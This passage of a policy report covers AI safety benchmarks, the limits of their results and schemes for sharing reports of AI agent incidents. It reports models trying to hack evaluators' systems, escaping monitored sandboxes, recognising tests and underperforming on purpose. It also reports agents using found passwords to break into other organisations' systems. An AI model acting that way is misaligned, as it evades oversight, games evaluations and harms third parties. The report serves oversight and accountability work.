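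The score is the percentage of responses that break the rules. A chatbot earns "Excellent" if this is 0.1% or less. Every other grade depends on a comparison with a reference score. To set it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that are fairly small and openly available, and uses the worse result of the two. Suppose the reference is 2%. The grades would then be:

| Share of harmful responses | Grade |
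|---|---|
| 0.1% or less | Excellent |
| Above 0.1%, up to 1% | Very Good |
| Above 1%, below 3% | Good |
| 3% to below 6% | Fair |
| 6% or more | Poor |

"Good" therefore means roughly as safe as a good small model that anyone can download. If those models improve, a chatbot could drop a grade without changing. Ghosh and colleagues expect this to happen and see it as a way to raise standards, but a buyer who reads only the label could easily misunderstand it.

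By May 2026, AILuminate had grown to 59,624 prompts and 477 images, covered English, French and Chinese, and had graded 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. It also has a separate test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In an early version of that test, MLCommons rated none of 39 systems above "Good" for resisting them. MLCommons did not name the systems, so customers could not tell from the results how well their own supplier's system resisted jailbreaks.

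Anyone may join the working group that develops AILuminate, with no experience required. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* lists the group's chairs as Joaquin Vanschoren, a Dutch academic, and Peter Mattson, a Google engineer and president of MLCommons. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part, along with dozens of universities and smaller firms. MLCommons' list of participating organisations includes no trade union.

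In February 2026, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that would let developers run private tests before release and would summarise the results in a risk label for buyers. Companies whose products AILuminate grades thus help to design and fund it. They have expertise that outsiders lack, and the secret prompts limit how far any one of them can tune its model to the test, but they also help to choose which harms it covers.

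### Would developers share their internal tests?

A library would be more useful for accountability if it held the tests that developers rely on when they decide whether to release a model. Developers have contributed a few of these. Inspect Evals includes OpenAI's GDPval tasks and ten tasks from Google DeepMind that measure whether a model could spread by itself, for instance by installing a model on another machine. Each company chose what to publish, so an outsider who runs these tests cannot tell what the company left out, or whether a worrying result on some other test led it to delay a release.

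Several groups proposed shared infrastructure for evaluations in 2025 and 2026:

- Abbas and colleagues called for a trusted central system through which researchers could use secret test sets without leaking them, and a shared database of logs. They did not name an organisation to run either.
- IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and others lead EveryEvalEver, a public database of results to which anyone can contribute. It had more than 22,000 model results by the time of IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.
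- The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June to write shared testing criteria. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are members.
- The US standards agency NIST widened the remit of its AI consortium in May and invited new members. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists building an "ecosystem" for evaluating AI among its tasks.

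There are also plans for a catalogue of reusable tests called SAFE, as part of efforts to share information about cybersecurity risks. The four projects above would make tests easier to compare and results easier to find, but none is a collection of developers' internal safety tests.

Developers have some good reasons to hesitate before publishing their tests. A test for help with biological weapons might itself be a useful guide to building one, and a model trained on a published test may pass it without being any safer. Abbas and colleagues add that if everyone draws on one library, an error in it will spread, and everyone may overlook the same dangers. These are reasons to restrict access to particular tests, but not to withhold a list of the tests a developer ran, with a description and date for each.

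### Open, part-secret or third-party?

A library can publish everything, as Inspect Evals mostly does, or withhold the questions it uses for official grades, as AILuminate does. In a third design, only a trusted organisation runs the tests, and outsiders see whatever it is allowed to report.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the benefit of secrecy. They listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead somebody making a decision, and gave each a severity between 0 and 1. They multiplied this by a likelihood, which starts at 1 and falls if the benchmark has precautions in place. One danger, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a test as often as they like and adjust their model until it passes. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which they judged to reduce the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls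 from 0.8 to 0.24. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, has no such restriction, so its risk stays at 0.8.

The numbers are expert guesses, and McGregor and several of his co-authors also worked on AILuminate. Their reasoning is still sound, and they admit that researchers learn more from a test they can download than from one kept secret.

The third-party design depends on what the tester may publish. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, described an arrangement in which developers could have it test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the US government's AI institute. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' terms for outside testers and found that they varied widely. Some testers could publish freely after a model's release if they tested the released version. Others had to let the company review and possibly redact the report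 first. OpenAI published agreed excerpts in the documents that accompany its models and had the final say over those excerpts.

| | Open | Part-secret | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A union | Can read every task and judge whether it resembles members' work | Can read the rules and sample questions | Can read whatever the tester and developer publish |
| A customer | Can run the test on the product it plans to buy | Can compare grades, if MLCommons or a similar body names the products | Can ask the supplier for the report and may be refused |
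| A journalist | Can rerun a published score and report a mismatch | Can confirm that a product received a grade, but not recalculate it | Can ask who did the testing and who controlled publication |

The best design depends on what the library is for. A union mainly needs to know whether a test is relevant, so it has to see the questions. A customer comparing chatbots may be better off with secret questions, because suppliers cannot prepare for them. For weapons knowledge, third-party testing is probably the only responsible choice, and the most important condition is then that the tester is free to publish.

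### Do any of the tests concern workers?

Inspect Evals includes tests of coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, bias, personality and writing. Some test whether a model will deceive its overseers, follow aviation regulations or answer exam questions for Thai school-leavers. Its tests of stereotypes might interest a union worried about automated hiring, although they examine a general model rather than the product an employer has bought. GDPval is the test most closely related to work, but it measures how well a model performs tasks such as writing a legal brief, not how a law firm would change its staffing as a result.

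AILuminate has even less on the subject. It counts encouraging labour trafficking as a harm, but its rules on hate explicitly permit a chatbot to demean people for their profession. Neither library's published list includes a test of how workers' pay, workload or job security change when an employer adopts a model.

The omission has a practical cause. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates benchmarks, which are usually automatic and easy to repeat, from controlled trials, in which some people use a model and others do not. Libraries are good at distributing benchmarks, but measuring effects on clerks would take something more like a trial. An employer could introduce the system in some offices before others, then compare errors, workloads and staff turnover over several months. Nobody could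 rerun that study with one command, but a library could publish the design and questionnaires so that a union in another firm could ask its employer to repeat it.

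## How much do published test results prove?

A journalist who reruns a developer's test and gets the same score has confirmed that the developer reported it correctly. The score may still be a poor guide to what the model can do or how much harm it might cause.

### Did the model earn the score?

Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which may include a test's questions and answers. This problem is known as contamination. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,205 new problems to match a popular public test in style and difficulty, and gave both sets to the same models. Some models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little difference. Safety tests can leak in the same way. A model trained to refuse one published request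 for a poison may comply when a user words it differently. AILuminate's secret prompts reduce this risk unless they leak.

A model can also score points by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. If the attempt had succeeded, the log might have recorded a pass.

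Other tests become too easy, which researchers call saturation. UK AISI has been building harder hacking tests since 2023 to keep up with the models, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Two of these tests simulate attacks with many steps. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a newer version of the model completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten, as ARY News reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Three successes in ten is a rough measurement, compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. But once models pass the hardest available test every time, evaluators can no longer use it to put an upper limit on what the models can do.

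Low scores can mislead too, because a model may not show its full abilities without suitable instructions, tools and enough attempts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed how much a question's wording can affect scores. They asked 12 models to read records of AI conversations and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, but Li and colleagues searched a pool of 20 for the combination that worked best for each model. The fixed set had understated the models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

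Developers have a commercial reason to try hard on a coding benchmark that customers will read about. They have much less reason to try hard on a test of whether a model could help make a weapon, since a low score makes the model easier to release. A report on a dangerous ability should therefore state which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how long the testers spent improving the instructions they gave it.

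### Which results do developers publish?

A developer that runs many tests can publish only the flattering results. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a rival developer, and the leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Even so, if 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best score will on average be about 10 points too high. Readers who see only that score cannot correct for this, and only someone with access to the developer's records could count the unpublished tests.

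Even an honestly reported figure depends on what the evaluators count. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes UK AISI research in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off environment, while a monitor watched their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs there. A report needs both figures, because the first better measures ability and the second better measures how often an escape would happen.

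### Does the test measure the danger?

In January 2026, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues published *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks meant to help prevent or reduce harm from AI. They examined which risks each benchmark tests for, how it measures them and how it connects those measurements to the world outside the test.

| Finding by Yu and colleagues | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
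|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test items | 186 |
| Tests only for known risks, with predetermined triggers | 170 |
| Relies mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Tests single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| Distinguishes between more and less severe harm | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for those distinctions | 14 |

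A fixed test for known dangers is reasonable to build, as long as nobody treats a good result as proof of general safety. But only 72 of the benchmarks came with an explicit account of what they miss. Relying on pass rates is probably a more serious problem. If a benchmark counts every failure equally, a rude joke affects the score as much as instructions for making a nerve agent. Researchers have also rarely checked how a model's score for toxic language relates to the harm users experience, so halving the score may not halve the harm.

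Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for benchmark designers. On coverage, designers should document what they leave out, search for unanticipated failures, and treat familiar technical problems such as contamination as safety problems. On the numbers, they should report failure rates as observed frequencies, not probabilities, and combine them with estimates of how often the relevant prompts occur in real use. After that adjustment, two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk. Designers should also justify their severity scales and allow a safety margin for what the test cannot capture, as engineers do. The remaining recommendations are to define each harm, record exact model versions and settings, draw test material from real conversations, and keep revising the benchmark with the people it is meant to protect.

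The reviewers had to use their own judgement to classify the benchmarks, and their counts weight an obscure benchmark the same as one every large developer uses. Even so, the failings are so common that a buyer should assume a safety benchmark has several of them unless its documentation shows otherwise.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网 reported this figure, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had written in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

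A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. The 96% also needs a comparison with real conversations, because a model that was equally suspicious in those would be no good at recognising tests. Li and colleagues made this comparison for earlier models, using 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, which means that, given one record of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise evaluations.

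Researchers agree less about whether recognising a test changes what models do. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they knew they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

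*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), seems to contradict this. One added sentence, telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The sentence also hinted at the benchmark's purpose, which may explain the apparent contradiction. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

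Models can also fail tests on purpose. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that led models to underperform. The researchers collected 2,419 questions that a model got wrong with such a prompt but right with an ordinary one. When they replaced the model's written reasoning with its reasoning from the ordinary run, it answered correctly in 99.3% of cases. The researchers designed the prompts to cause these failures, so the result does not establish that models often fail on purpose without such prompts, but it does mean that a low score is weak evidence of low ability.

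Developers have begun to measure this problem with tools that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic used them and judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot adjust the safety results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

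*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Reporting this was more useful than publishing a reassuring score that the evaluator did not trust.

### What does a perfect result rule out?

Suppose that a model fails none of 12,000 test prompts, the number in AILuminate's first official set. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing any one prompt is 1 − p. Its chance of passing all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 12,000 times. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

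(1 − p)^12,000 = 0.05

The solution is very close to 3/12,000, or 0.025%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.025% would mean about 250,000 failures over a billion similar prompts.

This is an upper limit, so the true number could be far lower or even zero. But to bring the limit down to one failure in a billion prompts, the model would have to pass about three billion without a failure.

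The same arithmetic applies to smaller tests. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in the four Claude models it tested. Such a result is more reassuring the more runs it covers, since 300 clean runs would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts are independent, random draws from the prompts that the model will meet later. It also assumes that the model's failure rate stays constant and that the grader notices every failure. Real use breaks all of these assumptions:

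- Test writers often produce many prompts from one idea. If the 12,000 prompts were variations on 100 ideas, and the model treated all variations of an idea alike, the test would contain only about 100 independent observations. The limit would rise from 0.025% to 3%.
- Attackers do not choose prompts at random. Someone who meets a refusal can reword the request until the model complies.
- Graders make mistakes. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.05%.
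- Developers update models and connect them to new tools, which can change the failure rate.

The limit also needs a downward correction, because AILuminate's prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users and most real prompts are nothing like them. If only one real prompt in a thousand were similar, the limit for a billion real prompts would be 250 failures, not 250,000. This is why Yu and colleagues want benchmark results combined with data on real use, which developers have and outsiders mostly lack.

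Serious failures can also be rare and clustered. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity for break-ins like those it had already found, and ended up with four severe incidents. If each took up one record, a random sample of 12,000 records would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, which had the same mistaken connection to the internet. Checking that partner's set-up would have been far more productive than drawing a larger random sample.

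### Is it safe to publish tests for dangerous abilities?

Outsiders could deal with many of these problems if developers published their tests in full, but publishing some tests would be dangerous. The scoring guide for a biological-weapons test, for example, contains answers that an amateur would need. If a hacking test scores attempts automatically, a criminal could use it to train an openly available model to hack better. Still, the case for secrecy is weaker for hacking tests than for biology tests, because defenders learn from the same exercises and many of the tasks come from public competitions.

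If test designers keep the items secret, as with AILuminate's official set, outsiders cannot spot a wrong answer or tell whether the developer has changed the test. The developer can easily fix the second problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file, a short code calculated from its contents, before running the test. The code does not reveal the questions, but an inspector who later sees the file can confirm that it is the same one.

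Staged access would let more people check a test's content. Everyone could read a description of the test, vetted researchers could see a sample, and government testers could see everything. But if the developer vetted the researchers, it could keep out its critics.

Another option is to publish summary results. UK AISI did this in December 2025 with a report on trends across more than 30 models, which techUK described in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute's research covered cyber, chemistry and biology capabilities. Summary results can show a legislator how fast dangerous abilities are improving, but they do little to help a customer choose between two products.

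Test designers can also ask about related knowledge that is safer to publish. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI did this in 2024 with WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, after filtering out the most sensitive material. Such questions are a less valid test of dangerous capabilities, because a model may answer textbook questions correctly without being able to guide anyone through the laboratory work.

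Even when a test covers biological weapons, a public summary can safely include the number of items, who wrote them, how experts scored on them, what help the model had and how uncertain the result is.

Running a dangerous test can cause harm. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October 2026, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Few newspapers or unions could take such precautions, so most would have to rely on someone else to run these tests even if they could obtain them.

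### Who can use a score, and for what?

A regulator can learn more from a failure than from a pass. If a model completes a simulated attack even once without cheating, it has that ability, however badly the test represents ordinary use. Bad behaviour in a test is also informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the real people it was targeting were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A developer therefore should not be able to dismiss a failure because the model thought it was in a test.

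A customer can use scores to compare two products if both were tested on the same version of the test under the same conditions and the gap is larger than the margin of error. This is usually safer than relying on either score alone, because many of a test's faults affect both products. The comparison is less reliable if one developer has trained its model on the questions or if one model is better at recognising when it is being tested.

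A union can cite a model's high GDPval score to start bargaining over how an employer will use the model, even though the test does not cover staffing. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that evaluators almost everywhere measure a model's outputs instead of outcomes for people, and that a test before release captures only one moment. A union negotiating for clerks should therefore ask which version of the model the developer tested and when, and ask the employer for its record of errors since it installed the system.

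## How can companies share information about cybersecurity risks?

Tests before release miss some failures, and a company that suffers one usually learns something other companies could use. Software security has long had ways to share such knowledge, and the main one is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a security flaw first reports it privately to those who can fix it. This gives the software's maker time to write a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and the finder publishes the details once users can protect themselves.

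Sharing information about a flaw gets complicated when many products contain it, because somebody has to contact all the makers and agree on a publication date with them. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. In 2020 it replaced its email process with a web platform called VINCE. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, people who find flaws can submit reports there, in some cases anonymously, and communicate directly with makers and coordinators.

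Companies cannot keep a flaw private for long, since attackers may discover it too. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported in August 2026 that hackers can use AI to write an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes. It cited an estimate by the security firm Mandiant that patches arrived an average of seven days after attacks.

Companies also warn one another through information sharing and analysis centres, membership organisations that usually serve a single industry. A bank under attack might pass on the internet addresses the attackers are using so that other banks can block them. A 2015 law protects American companies that share such information with the government or among themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains.

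### Why is a misbehaving agent harder to report?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose an agent finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a system that nobody meant it to access. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), the security specialist Jacob Krell pointed out that in such a case "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". (A vulnerability identifier is a public reference number for a specific flaw.) The agent might also behave well on the next run, so anyone who receives a report of the incident may struggle to reproduce the problem, and the developer may struggle to prove that it is gone.

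Krell's point needs some qualification, because there is usually something to repair. Somebody should have deleted the password, the agent's account probably had more access than it needed, and a monitor might have stopped the login. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a mistaken internet connection was an ordinary, fixable fault. But three or four different organisations may have to make these repairs, and none of the repairs changes the model's tendency to use whatever access it finds, so another customer's agent could do the same thing.

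Jailbreaks are closer to ordinary flaws, but when one works on several developers' models, no single developer is responsible for it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends that AI developers set up disclosure programmes to coordinate their response to such flaws and promise legal protection to outsiders who look for them. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a working demonstration of FLARE-AI, a reporting system meant to get the right details to the right people.

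The legal protection matters because looking for flaws can resemble hacking. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. K&L Gates notes that the policy does not prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and that a later administration could revise it.

### The 2024 proposal for dangerous capabilities

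Developers may also need to warn others about a model's capabilities, even when nothing has gone wrong. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for this, loosely modelled on vulnerability disclosure. Dual-use capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, could do serious harm but may also help defenders.

Under the proposal, a developer or researcher who found such a capability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to agencies and companies able to respond, before the public heard about them. For example, if a model was good at breaking into power-grid software, grid operators could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before the model's release.

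O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to assign the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that definitions of dual-use capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to over-report because they fear being punished for not reporting, or to under-report because they are unsure whether legal protections cover a particular report.

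The proposal built on reporting requirements in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal suggested that the Frontier Model Forum and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT Coordination Center, might help develop a common language for reports. The Forum now runs an information-sharing agreement among developers, and the institute runs part of a federal clearinghouse.

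### What do the Forum's members share?

The Forum announced its agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricted sharing to member firms and to three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data
- threats to models, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate one
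- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or preparing for incidents. If Microsoft learned about a jailbreak from Anthropic, it could train its own model to resist it but could not use the information to make a more attractive product.

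After a year, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information, including collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used it to improve their models' security. This is plausible because the members face many of the same attacks. But the update gives neither the number of reports shared nor an example of a danger that sharing averted, so outsiders cannot tell whether members exchange their most important findings or only the convenient ones.

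The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share it with governments. It has also used the shared information to develop guidance and test data on dangerous biology and hacking requests. It considers some of its planned tools too sensitive to release publicly.

### What does the federal clearinghouse do?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and help prioritise and distribute patches (Federal Register, 2026). Participation is voluntary. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse's launch in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle, and said it had already begun receiving and ranking reports.

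Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws that people find using AI. AI tools now produce so many reports that the volunteers who maintain free software struggle to keep up. According to K&L Gates, Gold Eagle collects these reports, removes duplicates and sends selected ones to VINCE for coordinated disclosure, but an editor at the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in the reports. As of 29 July, the administration had not published guidance on how companies could participate, how it would protect their submissions or how it would choose priorities.

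The Treasury leads the project with the defence department and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should instead rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned to raise awareness of flaws. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, saw "real value" in a clearinghouse that checked reports and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target for adversaries", and that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size.

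A month after the launch, the experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were still unsure how useful Gold Eagle would be. It also competes with industry projects, including one from IBM and Red Hat and another from the Linux Foundation. Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security firm, expected people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first and to use the clearinghouse when a problem needed national coordination.

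Gold Eagle would be of limited help with the agent that used a stray password. If the agent had exploited an unknown flaw in a server, the clearinghouse could help get the server patched, but it is not responsible for finding out why the agent attacked.

### What would SAFE add?

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for reporting what AI agents do. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat drafted the proposal with others in the alliance. Hugging Face had a particular reason to be interested because OpenAI models had broken into its systems.

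Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report, including cases where an AI system accesses another organisation's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or continues to probe a live system after its operator suspects it should not be there. Members would also have to report certain near misses. The requirement would apply whether or not anyone intended the event, and even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

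Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. He compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can record everything the model does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. An American pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA's system can usually avoid a penalty for it, but SAFE lacks formal protection for companies that report damaging facts about themselves.

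The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promised independent governance, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control. Several of the proposal's drafters sell security products and so have a commercial interest in the subject, so it will matter who chooses the people who analyse reports and write the recommendations.

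The main obstacle may be the Open Secure AI Alliance's membership. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the alliance started in July without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Companies that use those developers' models could still report what their agents did, but SAFE would need the developers' help to explain why a model behaved as it did. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

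| | Forum agreement | Gold Eagle | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants share | Model weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Software flaws, especially those found with AI | Agents' incidents and certain near misses, with evidence |
| Who receives it | Six member firms | Federal agencies and the CERT Coordination Center, then software makers | SAFE's analysts and affected organisations |
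| What the public may see | General guidance and progress updates | Patches and warnings | Some factual reports, tests, detection rules and guidance |
| Who governs it | The Forum, an industry body | The Treasury, with CISA and the defence department | An independent body, if the alliance adopts the draft |
| Stage reached in 2026 | In use since 2025 | Receiving reports since July | Draft open for comment in September |

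### Following a near miss through SAFE

Imagine a hospital group has joined SAFE and uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its own computers. The agent finds an old password in a shared folder and tries it on a server owned by the company that runs the group's payroll. The password has expired, so the login fails and the agent moves on. Staff notice the attempt in the logs the same day.

Under the draft, the hospital would tell the payroll company as soon as possible. It would also keep the agent's instructions, a record of its steps and tool calls, and details of the accounts and permissions it used. A second report by Cybersecurity Dive mentions a 72-hour deadline for telling customers about a credible exposure of data, but no data leaked in this case.

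The hospital would then have to decide whether this was a near miss that SAFE covers. If so, its first confidential report would be due by Friday, four business days after the discovery. The hospital would have to report even though the agent had mistaken the payroll server for part of the exercise, but it could explain the mistake in the report.

Besides examining the model, SAFE's analysts would ask why the password was still in the folder, why the agent could reach an outside server and why no monitor stopped it. Suppose they found four similar reports from other members, involving models from three developers. With only its own report, the hospital might have blamed its model, but the analysts could see that agents from several developers tended to try any password they came across.

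According to Axios's summary, the hospital would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate". It might argue that publication was not appropriate because nobody was harmed. Within 90 days, it would report on its repairs, such as deleting old passwords and blocking the agent's connections to outside servers.

SAFE could then publish a reusable test based on all five reports. The test would leave a decoy password in a folder, give an agent an unrelated task and count how often the agent tried the password. SAFE might add a detection rule that raises an alarm when an agent logs in with an account that nobody assigned to it. Another hospital could run the test before installing an agent, without learning whose near miss had inspired it. The test's designers would have to keep changing the decoy so that models did not learn to recognise it.

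Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable. When an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, the attempt rarely makes the news, so other companies running similar systems would not hear about it without a report.

### Why do firms share too little?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the hospital might keep quiet. Suppose a firm that reports a near miss loses 10 and gains 2, perhaps from useful advice. Nine other firms each gain 3 because they can prevent the same mistake. The total gain is 2 + (9 × 3) = 29, so reporting would leave the ten firms better off by 19 overall. But the firm that reports would lose 8 overall, so it stays silent.

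Suppose that each of the ten firms has one near miss. If they all report, each gains 2 from its own report and 27 from the others', and loses 10 by reporting, which leaves it 19 better off. But a firm that stayed silent while the others reported would gain 27 and lose nothing. If every firm reasons this way, none reports and none gains anything, even though every firm would prefer that they all report.

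Suppose that the cost of 10 consists of 5 from bad publicity, 4 from legal risk and 1 from staff time. The remedies then work as follows:

| Arrangement | Firm's cost of reporting | Firm's gain from reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 2 | Silence |
| Confidentiality | 5 | 2 | Silence |
| Legal protection | 6 | 2 | Silence |
| Confidentiality and legal protection | 1 | 2 | Report |
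| Duty to report, with an expected penalty of 9 for silence | 10 | 11, including the penalty avoided | Report |

With these numbers, confidentiality is not enough without legal protection, which is a reason to doubt SAFE's current design, since it offers confidentiality but no safe harbour. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But describing a criminal's attack on your company is less embarrassing than admitting that your own agent attacked somebody else, and may carry less legal risk.

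A duty to report works only if concealment is likely to be discovered. The expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, has to exceed 8 in this example. The fine would therefore have to exceed 32 if a regulator would discover one concealed event in four, and 800 if it would discover only one in a hundred. Near misses are especially easy to hide because there may be no victim to complain. For example, the Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip on their website until Anthropic told them. A duty to report therefore suits serious incidents better than near misses, unless inspectors can read a company's logs.

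A club can also make sharing a condition of membership. A firm would then rather share its report, at a net cost of 8, than lose access to the nine other reports, which are worth 27. The Forum partly works this way, since its members receive information that outsiders do not, but a member could probably withhold its most embarrassing findings without the others noticing.

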